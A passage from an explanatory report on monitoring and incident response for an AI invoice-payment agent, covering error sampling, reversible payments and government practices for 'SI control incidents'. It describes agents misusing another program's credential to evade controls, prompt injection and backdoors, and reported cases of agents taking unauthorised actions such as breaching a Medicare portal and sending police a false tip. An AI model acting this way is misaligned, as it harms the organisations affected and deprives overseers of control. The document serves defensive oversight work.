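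Much of what the company learns about whether its invoice agent decided correctly comes from complaints, which are biased towards underpayments. A supplier that the company hasn't paid will complain within weeks, while one that received $800 too much may say nothing. Rao and colleagues report a similar worry that only unhappy users respond to automated requests for feedback. If the company judged its agent by complaints alone, it would gradually favour an agent that overpays.

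A random sample avoids this bias. Each month, staff could pick 100 paid invoices at random and ask the warehouse and purchasing department what happened. If 10 in 2,000 payments were wrong and staff recognised every error in the sample, they would find one every two months on average. The company could decide in advance to pause the agent and investigate whenever a sample contains at least two wrong payments.

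At the normal error rate, the monthly sample would trigger a pause by chance in about 9% of months, or roughly once a year. If the error rate tripled, the chance of a pause would be 44% in any given month and about 83% within three months. Sampling is therefore a reasonable way to notice slow deterioration, but the company still needs caps and alarms for sudden losses.

### Designing for reversal

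A payment is easiest to reverse before it is sent. Since many invoices allow 30 days for payment, the company could hold approved payments until the following afternoon and compare them with its records again just before sending them. If the warehouse entered the return on the evening of the approval, the software would catch the filter payment. The agent would have to process each invoice a day earlier to avoid late payments.

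Once the money has gone, staff have to recover the $800, correct the stock figure and place the postponed order. They should add correcting entries and keep the old ones, which show what other systems relied on. Backups need similar protection, since the PocketOS agent could delete them as well as the database.

Records can also help an organisation limit a correction to what the problem affected. Japan's AI safety institute (Japan AISI) warns that an organisation unable to tell how far an incident reaches may suspend its whole system unnecessarily. If the invoice company can see that the problem affects only goods with a return in progress, it could hold the 30 or so invoices for those goods and let the agent continue with the rest.

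Some mistakes can't be reversed. If the agent emails one supplier's prices to another, the company can't make the recipient forget them. For such actions, the company has to rely on checks beforehand.

### When the agent is the source of an incident

An overpayment within the agent's limits mostly calls for correction, while an agent that gets around its controls also calls for an investigation. NIST, NSA and CISA published ten practices for such cases on 16 October 2026, using the term "super intelligence" (SI) for AI. The practices fall into five phases, which the invoice company could adapt as follows.

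| Phase | What the agencies recommend | What the invoice company could do |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Limit access, define how severe an incident is, and run drills | Practise stopping the agent and paying suppliers by hand for a day |
| Detect | Monitor the model, its software, the host computer and the network, and plant decoys | Leave a fake payment credential where the agent has no reason to look |
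| Respond | Preserve evidence, stop the agent, pause similar ones and revoke credentials | Save the logs and cancel the agent's tokens |
| Recover | Rebuild from verified copies and confirm that the new controls would have caught the incident | Replay the same invoices with the payment tool disconnected |
| Report | Tell affected parties, meet legal reporting duties and share lessons | Notify the suppliers and the bank |

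The agencies also recommend shutdown policies for when a monitor fails or someone tampers with it, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. At the invoice company, all payments could stop automatically if the log server failed, until it was working again. An automatic stop matters because agent failures could unfold faster than human responders can react, as participants in a NIST workshop warned, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

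The agencies call such a case an "SI control incident", in which the AI system is the source, rather than the target, of a significant uninstructed action that compromises the controls defining the agent's task or ensuring human oversight. The filter payment probably doesn't qualify, because the agent made an ordinary mistake and a clerk approved it. If the agent found another program's payment credential and used it to pay an invoice that a manager had put on hold, that would qualify. The agencies also define a near-miss as an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident.

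The agencies' definition of "uninstructed" excludes actions caused by prompt injection or a deliberate backdoor. An expert at BeyondTrust, which sells identity security, objected to this in an article the company sponsored. According to Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟*, he argued that the distinction is hard to apply because, during an incident, investigators usually don't know why an agent is behaving as it is. They have only an identity, its permissions and a log of actions.

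BeyondTrust benefits from an emphasis on identity, but the objection is a good one. A log entry showing that the agent used another program's credential looks the same whether the cause was hidden text in an invoice, a backdoor or the agent's own choice. Knowing the cause is still useful later, since hidden text is addressed by changing what the agent reads, while an action the agent chose itself may require the developer to retrain the model.

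The company should therefore stop the agent, revoke its credentials and save the evidence before trying to classify the incident. It could then rerun the agent many times on the saved invoice, with and without any suspicious text. If the agent misused the credential only when the text was present, prompt injection would be the likely cause. If it never misused the credential in the reruns, the cause would remain uncertain, because an agent can respond differently to the same input.

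Such an investigation is possible only if the evidence still exists when someone learns of the problem. Between July and October 2026, AI companies disclosed that agents had taken a series of unauthorised actions during training and evaluation, one of which affected the portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after the breach, according to TechRadar. An organisation that keeps logs for 90 days, as is typical, would have had six days left to save its earliest evidence.

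Other cases took just as long to surface. A false tip that an Anthropic model sent to police in Philadelphia on 18 July went undetected for 72 days. Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies in May, and by then any logs of the breach kept for only 90 days would have been deleted. Keeping logs longer needn't cost much. If each of the invoice agent's decision records took up one megabyte, a year of them would fill only 24 gigabytes. The company would have to restrict access to the records because they would contain its suppliers' prices and bank details.
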